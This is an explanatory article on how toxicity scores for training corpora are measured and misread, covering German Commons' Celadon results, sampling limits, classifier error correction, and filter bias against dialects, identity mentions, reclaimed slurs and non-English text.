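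The harm done by wrongly flagging non-toxic text depends on how flagged text is treated. Deleting a harmless page matters little to a developer who has more web text than they can use, but it matters a lot in a small collection of old books. An unnecessary warning uses some computing time and adds a few odd sentences to the corpus, while an unnecessary rewrite can falsify a source. Arnett and colleagues therefore sensibly set a higher threshold for rewriting than for warnings. However, basing that threshold on the total score is a weakness, because a text that covers many categories isn't necessarily the one that most needs rewriting.

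### Checking texts near the threshold

Precision is an average over all flagged texts, including the obvious cases, but moving a threshold slightly affects only the texts close to it. A developer should therefore have people read a random sample of those texts. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should be where about one text in five is toxic. If readers find 30 toxic texts among 200 sampled from just above the current threshold, the rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the threshold is probably somewhat too low.

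Such checks can reveal errors that no formula would predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the 0–5 safety classifier of Maini and colleagues on text from the Olmo 3 corpus and then regraded samples. Of 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5, the highest grade, only 2.7% were severe and 61% were harmless. Typical false positives were records of who owns a web address, safety data sheets for chemicals, spam and program code. A developer who knows this can exempt whole types of documents from the filter, which may help more than any change of threshold.

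The regrading also lowered the score of 85% of the documents first scored 3 and 98% of those first scored 4. A developer who deleted everything originally scored 4 or higher would therefore have lost mostly milder or harmless text.

A sample from above the threshold gives no information about the toxic texts below it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also checked 1,000 documents that scored 3 or 4 and found that only three (0.3%) were severe, compared with 2.7% of those that scored 5. The group with the lower rate can still contain more severe documents if it is large enough. If nine documents scored 3 or 4 for every one that scored 5, half of the severe documents in those three grades would be among the 3s and 4s.

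Texts that the classifier scores as harmless are the hardest to check, because toxic ones are rare among them. If people read 300 of these texts and find nothing toxic, the true share could still be as high as 1%. In a corpus where 1% of all texts are toxic, that result would be compatible with a filter that catches almost nothing. A useful estimate of recall requires either labelling thousands of texts or oversampling those that score just below the threshold and correcting for the uneven selection.

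## What a low average score says about a corpus

Developers also use toxicity scores to describe a finished corpus. They score a sample, report that nearly all of it is close to zero, and conclude that the text is safe to train on. This reasoning failed for German Commons, a collection of openly licensed German text.

The universities of Kassel and Leipzig and the research centre hessian.AI led the German Commons project, according to The Decoder's *German Commons shows that big AI datasets don't have to live in copyright limbo*. They released the corpus in October 2025. It contains 35.8 million documents and 154.56 billion tokens, according to its *Datasheet*. Newspapers and books, many of them scanned, make up more than four fifths of the text.

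### A test that no corpus could fail

German Commons removed duplicates, scanning errors and personal data but did not filter for toxicity. It ran Celadon on 385,467 paragraphs to check whether toxicity was a problem. The paper describes Celadon's scale as running from 0 to 7 in each category, with 0 to 3 counting as non-toxic. No paragraph scored above 3, and the paper concludes that the corpus contains very little harmful text.

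Celadon's highest level is 3, so any text would have produced the same result, even a corpus made up entirely of calls for genocide.

The German Commons developers probably confused the levels for single categories with total scores. Under the rule that Arnett and colleagues published for Celadon, the toxic bands generally start at totals of 4 and 7 across all five categories. In the German Commons results, the developers applied the boundary of 4 to each category separately, labeling 0 to 3 "non-toxic" and 4 or more "mildly toxic". They therefore counted level 3, the grade for open hatred and calls for violence, as "non-toxic".

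### Rereading the scores

The scores themselves are still useful. The table gives the published shares, with the average level worked out from them.

| Category | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 0.12 |
| Gender and sexuality | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.03 |
| Religion | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Ability | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 0 |
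| Violence and abuse | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0.20 |

The developers report that on average 95% of paragraphs scored 0. That figure is the mean of the five percentages in the level 0 column, but it is easily mistaken for the share of paragraphs that scored 0 on all five measures. The Decoder, for example, reported that about 95% of the texts had scored as harmless.

The share of paragraphs above 0 in at least one category must be higher than 5%, and the table sets limits on it. Violence alone puts 14% of paragraphs above 0, so the share can't be smaller than that. It would be exactly 14% if every paragraph that scored for race, gender, religion or ability also scored for violence. At the other extreme, no paragraph scores in more than one category, and the shares simply add up: 6% + 2% + 3% + 1% + 14% = 26%. In general, if *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the shares above 0 in the five categories, then:

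max(*a*₁, …, *a*₅) ≤ share above 0 in any category ≤ *a*₁ + … + *a*₅

Between about 54,000 and 100,000 of the sampled paragraphs therefore scored above 0 in at least one category. Rounding in the published figures could move the lower limit by half a percentage point and the upper limit by two and a half. In Celadon's training set, the shares of samples scoring above 0 in each of the five categories add up to 64%, but only about half of the samples score above 0 in any category. If the categories overlap to the same degree in German Commons, about 20% of its sampled paragraphs scored above 0 in at least one.

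Most of these paragraphs are at level 1 for violence, which may be no more than a newspaper's report of a fight. At the severe end of the scale, about 1% of paragraphs reached level 3 for violence and about 1% for race and origin, or some 3,900 paragraphs each. Because the percentages are rounded, 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so each count could be as low as 1,900 or as high as 5,800. For gender, religion and ability, the rounded figure is zero, but there could still be up to 1,900 paragraphs at level 3 in each category.

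Under Arnett and colleagues' rule, every paragraph with a 3 in any category needs at least a content warning, so the rule would flag at least about 1% of the sample. The stricter rule from Weights & Biases, which flags any level of 2 or higher, would flag between 5% and 11%. None of these figures is the true share of toxic text, because Celadon tends to score too high, above all for violence. German Commons may well be a reasonable corpus, but its developers haven't shown that it is.

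German Commons also does not look cleaner than unfiltered text. Across the 13 collections in ToxicCommons, two of which are German (one from newspapers), Arnett and colleagues found level 3 in 0–3% of texts. For each category other than violence, generally less than 5% of texts scored above 0. The German Commons figures fall in the same range, except for race and origin, which is slightly above it at 6%. The comparison is rough because Llama labelled ToxicCommons and Celadon scored German Commons.

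The two corpora also share some text, since German Commons takes some of its public-domain books and periodicals from Common Corpus. Mozilla's *Announcing Common Corpus* mentions a clean-up of harmful passages in Common Corpus, but the clean-up can't have changed the averages much, because PleIAs rewrote only about 1% of the data.

The German Commons developers are more careful in the datasheet. To the standard question of whether the data might be offensive or threatening, they answer "Potentially yes". They explain that the texts span centuries and may include views now considered offensive, and that the size of the corpus makes "comprehensive content moderation infeasible". This answer is a better guide than the toxicity scores for deciding whether to train on German Commons.

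### How a mean hides a tail

Even a correctly described average would have said little about the worst text. The average level for race and origin in German Commons is 0.12. Two invented archives of 100,000 paragraphs can have the same average:

- In an archive of gossip columns, 12,000 paragraphs hint at some prejudice (level 1) and the rest score 0.
- In an archive of recipes, somebody has misfiled a box of racist pamphlets. They supply 4,000 paragraphs at level 3, and the rest score 0.

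A developer might keep the gossip columns as they are, but would certainly want to find the pamphlets. The average doesn't reveal that they exist, because it spreads their scores over 96,000 paragraphs about soup. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of paragraphs at levels 1, 2 and 3, the mean is:

*m* = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + 3*s*₃

Many combinations of the three shares give the same *m*, but a low mean does limit the size of the tail, the small share of texts with the highest scores. Since no share can be negative, *s*₃ can't exceed *m*/3. With a mean of 0.12, at most 4% of paragraphs can be at level 3, and the recipe archive reaches that limit.

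A large corpus can have a very low mean score and still contain a lot of highly toxic text. A mean of 0.003 allows up to 0.1% of paragraphs to be at level 3. In a corpus the size of German Commons, with paragraphs of equal length, that would be 155 million tokens.

In German Commons, race and origin has a lower average score than violence (0.12 against 0.20), but nearly all of its average comes from levels 2 and 3, while more than half of the average for violence comes from level 1. Ranking the two categories by average would therefore put violence first, even though race and origin is more worrying.

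One alternative is to average only the worst texts. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, does this with Detoxify scores for text written by language models. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, a small Qwen model's continuations had a mean score of 0.0027, while the worst tenth averaged 0.0206. The worst tenth therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total Detoxify score.

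The size of the slice matters, however. The worst tenth of the gossip archive averages 1.0 and the worst tenth of the recipe archive 1.2, which is only a small difference. The worst hundredth averages 1 in the gossip archive and 3 in the recipe archive. With only four levels, it is simpler to publish the share of texts at each level, as the German Commons developers did. The shares need enough decimal places to show the rare levels.

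### What a sample can rule out

The German Commons sampled 10,000 paragraphs at random from each source, or fewer where a source was too small. This gives fairly precise figures for small sources, which a sample from the whole corpus would barely include. But the combined figures don't describe the corpus, because small sources are overrepresented in them.

The German edition of Wikivoyage, a travel guide, makes up 0.03% of the tokens in German Commons, and YouTube-Commons, a set of video transcripts, about 9%, but each supplies 2.6% of the sample. At least eight of the 41 sources are collections of German federal court rulings. They could account for a fifth of the sample, although legal text of every kind is only about 2% of the corpus.

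To get a rate for the whole corpus, a developer has to weight each source's rate *p* by its share *w* of the text:

corpus rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose a newspaper archive makes up 91% of a corpus and 3% of the archive's paragraphs are toxic. Nine other sources make up 1% each and contain nothing toxic. Equal samples from all ten sources would give a toxic share of 0.3%, but the true share is 2.7%. The German Commons reports only small differences between subject areas, so weighting the sources by size might not change its results much. Weighting would require only the results for each source, with no new scoring.

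Samples can also miss rare text altogether. If a share *p* of a corpus is toxic, the probability that *n* random draws contain none of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a result is compatible with any *p* for which this probability is at least 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Finding nothing in 10,000 paragraphs is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as 0.03%. That rate would amount to more than 4 million of the 14.5 billion German tokens in YouTube-Commons. Even if the German Commons sample had been a simple random draw of 385,467 paragraphs from the whole corpus, and none had been found, the true rate could still have been about 8 in a million.

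The calculation assumes that the classifier recognises every toxic paragraph. If its recall is *R*, the limit rises to 3/(*nR*). Celadon's recall for level 3 in race and origin was 64%, so if it scored 10,000 paragraphs and gave none of them a 3 in that category, the limit would be 0.047%.

A limit that sounds tiny can still be large enough for a whole book. The digitised collections of the Berlin State Library, one source of German Commons, contain about 25,000 literary works. If they were all equally long, each would make up 0.004% of the source, and a random sample of 10,000 paragraphs would have a 67% chance of containing nothing from a given book. A developer worried about particular titles should search the catalogue for them.

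Small samples can mislead even when they contain some toxic text. In Zhou's trial, the worst 5% of 2,000 continuations came to only 100 texts, and adding random noise to the model's input seemed to change the shape of that tail dramatically. When Zhou repeated the test with 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009 on the same measure. A source in German Commons with 1% of its paragraphs at level 3 would also contribute about 100 of them, enough to estimate a rough rate but not to compare sources in detail.

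### Different instruments and units

The rate also depends on the tool. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten large corpora for toxic language, once with a word list and once with a classifier. Of the 365 million documents in C4, the word list flagged 0.01% (about 36,000) and the classifier flagged 5.75% (about 21 million).

The word list gives such a low figure because C4's developers had already used a similar one to delete pages, so the test mainly confirms that the deletion worked. In the entire corpus, Elazar and colleagues found only 47 uses of offensive terms that don't refer to minorities, whereas most of the other corpora had millions. They still found 158,000 offensive references to minorities because their list differs somewhat from the one used for C4.

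Elazar and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect subtleties that C4's word list missed. That probably explains some of it, but the classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, also makes mistakes. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the gap is toxicity and how much is classifier error.

The unit of counting matters just as much. Elazar and colleagues ran the classifier on each sentence and called a document toxic if any sentence was, so long documents had more chances to be labeled toxic. The table compares four of the corpora, with document lengths calculated from their published totals.

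| Corpus | Contents | Average tokens per document | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by word list | Offensive terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 13 | 1.09% | 0.89% | 946 |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 421 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 1 |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 970 | 16.47% | 13.8% | 477 |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 5,341 | 9.56% | 17.0% | 136 |

Of the ten corpora, peS2o has the highest share of documents with a listed term. Elazar and colleagues find this surprising for a collection that doesn't come from the web, but the length of scientific papers probably explains much of it. Counted per token, offensive terms are seven times as common in the image captions as in peS2o, even though very few captions contain one. A developer who deletes whole documents needs the count per document, while the rate per token is closer to what a model reads in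 training.

False positives also accumulate over a document. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a document of *k* harmless sentences with this probability:

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If sentences average 25 tokens and the classifier wrongly flags one sentence in 2,000, an average C4 page, with about 17 sentences, has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. An average peS2o paper, with about 214 sentences, has a 10% chance, which would be enough to account for every paper the classifier flagged. Errors tend to cluster in practice, so the real figure is likely to be lower, but the false-positive rate per sentence is still a poor guide to the rate per document.

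*BeanCounter* (2024), on a corpus of business documents, analyses single sentences, which average 54 tokens, about as long as the texts that toxicity classifiers are trained on. The paper also adjusts its comparison sample from C4 so that both samples mention the same demographic groups equally often. Otherwise, a difference in subject matter could have looked like a difference in toxicity. The paper cites another rate from earlier work, 0.2% of documents in a corpus used by Touvron and colleagues at Meta. This rate and the one for C4 come from different instruments, so they don't show that Meta's corpus was nearly 30 times cleaner than C4.

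### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If a developer knows how often a classifier errs, the share of flagged texts can be turned into an estimate of prevalence. The flagged share *f* is the denominator of the earlier precision formula, with prevalence *π*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*:

*f* = *πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*

Solving for *π* gives:

*π* = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

For C4, *f* is 5.75%. Elazar and colleagues don't give error rates for whole documents. If recall is assumed to be 80% and the false-positive rate 5%, the estimate is 0.75% / 75%, or 1%.

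This estimate is extremely sensitive to the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 6% | −0.3% |

An error of one percentage point in *F* either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Recall matters far less because so few documents are toxic. With *F* at 5%, changing the recall from 60% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 1.4% to 0.8%.

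Measuring *F* accurately enough requires reviewers to read many documents. If they checked 1,000 harmless C4 documents and found that the classifier had flagged 50, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to 2.8%. To measure *F* to within 0.2 points, they would have to check about 46,000 harmless documents, and the prevalence could still be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%. Labelling a random sample of the corpus directly, or using one to correct machine labels as Yue and Vance do, is usually a better use of the reviewers' time.

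The error rate also has to come from text similar to the corpus. Celadon gave 4% of the German Commons paragraphs a 2 or 3 for violence. With the error rates from its own test set (79% recall and 5.0% false positives), the estimated prevalence is −1.4%, which is impossible. With the lower false-positive rate of 2.6% for texts that Llama graded 0, it is 1.8%. The violence scores are therefore compatible with almost no severe text or with a fair amount of it.

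The result for race and origin is the best reason in the published figures to doubt that harmful content in German Commons is minimal. Celadon gave 5% of the paragraphs a 2 or 3 in this category, and its false-positive rate on the test set was 1.4%. With an assumed recall of 80%, the corrected estimate is 4.6%. This estimates the share of paragraphs that Llama would have scored 2 or 3, rather than the share that careful German readers would, and it is affected by the uneven sampling of the sources.

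### Scores that bunch at the ceiling

A developer who has found the most toxic texts in a corpus may still not know how toxic they are, because Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1 and Zhou found that they cluster just below that limit. Zhou had four language models each continue 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations. Among the worst 1% of texts from one model, Mistral-Nemo, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95.

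Detoxify gave nearly the same score to three of Mistral-Nemo's continuations that are all full of swearing but describe events of very different seriousness. In one, a character talks about a murder and says it will be his last (0.9956). Another is a football fan's rant about a losing season (0.9951), and the third reports passengers shouting at a driver (0.9978).

The ceiling also distorts statistics about the tail. Zhou estimated the tail index, a number that is positive if extreme values thin out slowly, near zero if they thin out quickly, and negative if they stop at a fixed limit. Depending on where the tail was taken to begin, the raw scores for Mistral-Nemo gave 1.21 or −1.01, which are opposite conclusions about the same texts. Zhou then stretched the scale with the logit transform:

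*s*′ = log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Converting the scores to log-odds turns 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, which removes the upper limit. On the new scale, the index for the worst 1% of texts was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, and the standard statistical model for tails fitted the data.

The transform repairs the statistics but can't add information about severity. The murder now scores 5.4, the football rant 5.3 and the argument involving passengers 6.1, so the report of an argument still scores higher than the murder. Detoxify was trained to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and a higher score mainly means greater confidence that the text is toxic. Heavy swearing apparently raises that confidence.

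Zhou studied text written by models, but a developer who scores a training corpus with Detoxify faces the same ceiling. Celadon's ceiling is lower, because its top level covers everything from a slimming column to incitement. The quickest way to learn what the tail of German Commons contains would be to have German speakers read a few hundred paragraphs chosen at random from those at level 3 for violence and for race and origin.

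## Errors on dialect, identity terms and other languages

A toxicity filter's false positives are more common in some dialects, in some languages, and in sentences that mention certain groups of people. The overall error rate doesn't reveal these differences, just as Cohen's kappa didn't reveal the extra flags on comments containing "you".

### How harmless words become signs of toxicity

A classifier can learn a false association even from correct labels. Suppose that 1,000 training comments contain the word "gay" and that half of them are abusive, because people on that site often used the word as an insult. "My brother is gay" contains nothing else that stands out, so the classifier scores it near 0.5. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives a real example from toxic-bert, an older model trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that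 lady" a score of 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim 0.90.

The labels can also be wrong. Many African Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Its speakers may leave out "is" ("She at the library studying") or use a double negative ("I ain't bothering nobody"). Raters who don't know the dialect, or who look down on it, may label a friendly remark as hostile, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to make the same mistake.

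Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five classifiers rated tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard English.

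Neither comparison shows how much of the gap is error, because the two groups of tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues' experiment with raters is better evidence because the tweets stayed the same. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that, in later work by Sap and others, people with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

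### What C4's word list removed

Word lists can penalise a dialect even though they are not trained. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the list used to filter C4 removed African American English disproportionately. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted again with a dialect detector and found 447,032 documents in the dialect among the 395 million in C4 before filtering, and 280,604 among the 365 million left afterwards. The list therefore removed 37% of the documents in the dialect but only about 8% of all documents.

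This result is less certain than it looks because the detector often picked out documents with no features of African American English. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents it had picked out and found features of the dialect in 45% of those where its confidence was lowest, but in only 23% of those where it was highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of what the word list removed was spam rather than everyday speech. But a separate grammar detector detected every feature of the dialect less often after filtering, and sentences that leave out "is" went from the most common feature to a far less common one, which suggests that filtering also removed real uses of the dialect.

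Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity on web documents. Thirteen gave African American English lower average scores than mainstream English, which makes it more likely to be removed. This test used only documents that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be African American English, the range in which the native speakers had confirmed the fewest as such. A second test avoided this problem by using transcripts of real conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts higher than tweets and hip hop lyrics, so the vocabulary of lyrics and social media probably lowers a text's score more than its grammar does.

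Errors on African American English can also occur after pretraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work showing that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during later training, were 4% less accurate on average for texts close to this dialect.

### Why one threshold leaves a gap

Raising the threshold did not remove the disparity when Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes, where it flags everything or nothing. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English, and the "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for African American English (0.046 against 0.005).

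Ghimire assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and therefore counts every one of these flags as a false positive. Some tweets surely weren't harmless, and if one group's tweets contained more insults, correct flags would explain part of the gap. The dialect labels come from the same detector that Deas and colleagues used, but its developers built it for tweets, so it suits this data.

Still, the pattern is what one would expect whenever harmless texts from one group score higher than those from another. Suppose that harmless scores in each dialect follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The false-positive rate at threshold *t* is:

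*F* = 1 − Φ((*t* − *μ*) / *σ*)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the invented example below, *μ* is half a standard deviation higher in dialect B than in dialect A. Toxic texts score the same in both dialects, averaging 2.5 standard deviations above harmless texts in dialect A.

| Threshold (standard deviations above A's harmless mean) | Harmless texts flagged in A | Harmless texts flagged in B | B's rate divided by A's | Toxic texts caught |
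|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 21.7% | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 80% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 57% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 | 28% |

Raising the threshold narrows the gap from almost 12 percentage points to less than half a point. But a growing share of the harmless texts still flagged comes from dialect B, and the filter ends up missing most of the toxic text.

### Mentions of gender and origin

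Filters can also flag mentions of some groups of people more often than others, whoever wrote the text. In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of sentences that mention someone's gender or origin, taken from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. They tested three guardrail models and four filters for training data: two word lists (Shutterstock's and Hatebase) and two classifiers (Dolma's, and HateBERT, which was trained on text from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse). The table gives the percentage of mentions that each system flagged.

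| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | Word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma | Classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | Classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
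| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Four systems flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Only one of the four, Shutterstock's word list, is a training-data filter. The others are guardrails, which developers normally run on chatbot conversations. Dolma's classifier flagged slightly fewer transgender mentions than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that filters in general over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too broad.

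In their earlier benchmark, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that every word list and toxicity classifier they tested removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In the 2026 audit, the difference was 14 percentage points for Shutterstock's list and 2 for Dolma's classifier.

The flag rates cover both harmful and harmless sentences. If pornography makes up a larger share of the web pages that mention transgender people, even an accurate filter for sexual content would flag those mentions more often. Measuring bias would require flag rates for harmless sentences alone.

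The base for these percentages is also unclear. Stranisci and colleagues describe it as the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. In that case the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for every group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%.

If the percentages are calculated only from flagged sentences, Dolma's result is hard to interpret. Suppose that its classifier flags 1% of all sentences about either group, while a word list flags 2% of those about cisgender people and 4% of those about transgender people, with no overlap. The classifier would then account for a third of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and a fifth of those about transgender people, even though it flags both groups at the same rate. A classifier biased against transgender people could likewise appear neutral.

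The figures for Central America probably reflect a few websites more than the region. Shutterstock's list consists mostly of sexual terms, and 99.3% of the sentences contained at least one of them, which can't be true of ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama. A batch of near-identical sex advertisements would explain both this rate and the low rate for Dolma's classifier, which was trained on rude comments and would miss a politely worded advertisement.

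Stranisci and colleagues don't test for such a cluster. A region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis, and the confidence intervals for the flag rates treat every sentence as independent, even if hundreds come from one site. Until someone checks the source pages, the near-total flagging is weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

### The 500 hand-labelled sentences

Two linguistics students interning on the project read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, describes how doctors examine a wart.

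The annotators weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, so a sentence they kept may still be harmful. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). The sample is weighted towards disputed cases, so annotators would probably accept more of the filters' decisions on ordinary flagged text.

The annotators gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If both wanted to remove about the same number, these figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of the sentences. Both would have removed only about 9%, and they would have disagreed on 15%. The audit supports the claim that filters remove much that people would keep, but it used only two annotators, and a different pair could easily have produced a different percentage.

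### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclamation. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues made templates from 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted eight slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators considered 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if not. The right label for about two thirds of the texts therefore depends on who wrote them, which training corpora seldom record.

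The models that Dorn and colleagues tested flagged most of these texts even when the author belonged to the group. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 18%, only slightly above the 15.5% it would have had by flagging everything. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about four in five of the harmless texts.

Telling the models about the author's identity made little difference by itself. Adding four examples with step-by-step reasoning cut Llama 2's false-positive rate from roughly 70% to 21%, but also lowered its recall from 90% to 78%.

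Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on 464 texts whose wording makes it clear that the author belongs to the group. No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these, even with the worked reasoning, but the low scores mostly reflect how rare harmful texts were. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 were harmful, so even a modest number of false alarms would greatly reduce precision. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 59% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with about 81% in the full set, so it apparently made some use of these clues to the author's identity.

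Dorn and colleagues also made the test hard by starting from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. Detoxify did better on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang that isn't limited to slurs.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts with reclaimed and hateful uses of three slurs. Agreement with the majority of in-group annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was below zero for almost every system. WildGuard, a moderation system built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

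Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. This is hard to establish from the labels, which come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, because the annotators agreed least about the n-word. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa but for larger groups of raters, was 0.06 for that word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. When agreement is this low, the majority label might change if one annotator dropped out, so a model can't match it well.

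Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This improved the results for four systems and worsened them for two. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, gained the most, with its F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But a note that reclaimed language is allowed lowered its scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones. Much of the gain therefore came from the model becoming more lenient in general, which also lets more abuse through.

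### Scores in different languages

The same threshold can also be stricter in one language than in another. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) used Perspective scores collected in 2023 to compare German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed roughly ten times as many in German as in English.

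Nogara and colleagues tested whether translation software had toned down the insults by translating Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher, although such summaries are seldom rude. More than 10% of all German scores fell on a few exact values, which suggests a fault in the model.

Perspective is closing, but newer systems have similar problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. The test sentences were either hateful but free of offensive words, or harmless but similar to hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. One toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and missed 54% of the hateful ones. In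 Portuguese, it flagged 58% of the harmless sentences and missed 25% of the hateful ones.

Larger models made fewer errors in most languages, but not all. Sabadin and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, with 0.5 equal to chance. The largest Qwen3Guard model reached 0.84 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. It missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so a developer who checked only false positives would think the model treated Hindi speakers best.

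The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so these error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary web text. All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm, but they published the outputs for every test sentence, so others can check the figures.

Celadon's developers apply one set of thresholds to nine languages. If Celadon's scores shift with language as Perspective's do, every toxicity figure for German Commons would be distorted, and detecting the shift would require human labels for German text.

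### Remedies

Telling raters about dialect takes little effort, and Sap and colleagues' experiment supports doing so. Developers can do the same for an LLM annotator by adding a line to the prompt, but they need to test its effect. When Yue and Vance told Claude Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, the false trend grew.

Balancing the training data addresses associations that a classifier learns from correctly labeled texts. In the earlier example, adding harmless comments that contain "gay" would lower the share of comments with that word that are abusive, and so lower the score for "My brother is gay". Sabadin and colleagues describe indirect evidence from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. Four older models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but judged only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute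 this gap to harmless swearing being common in training data and harmless slurs being rare. More examples can't help when a text's meaning depends on who wrote it and the author is unknown.

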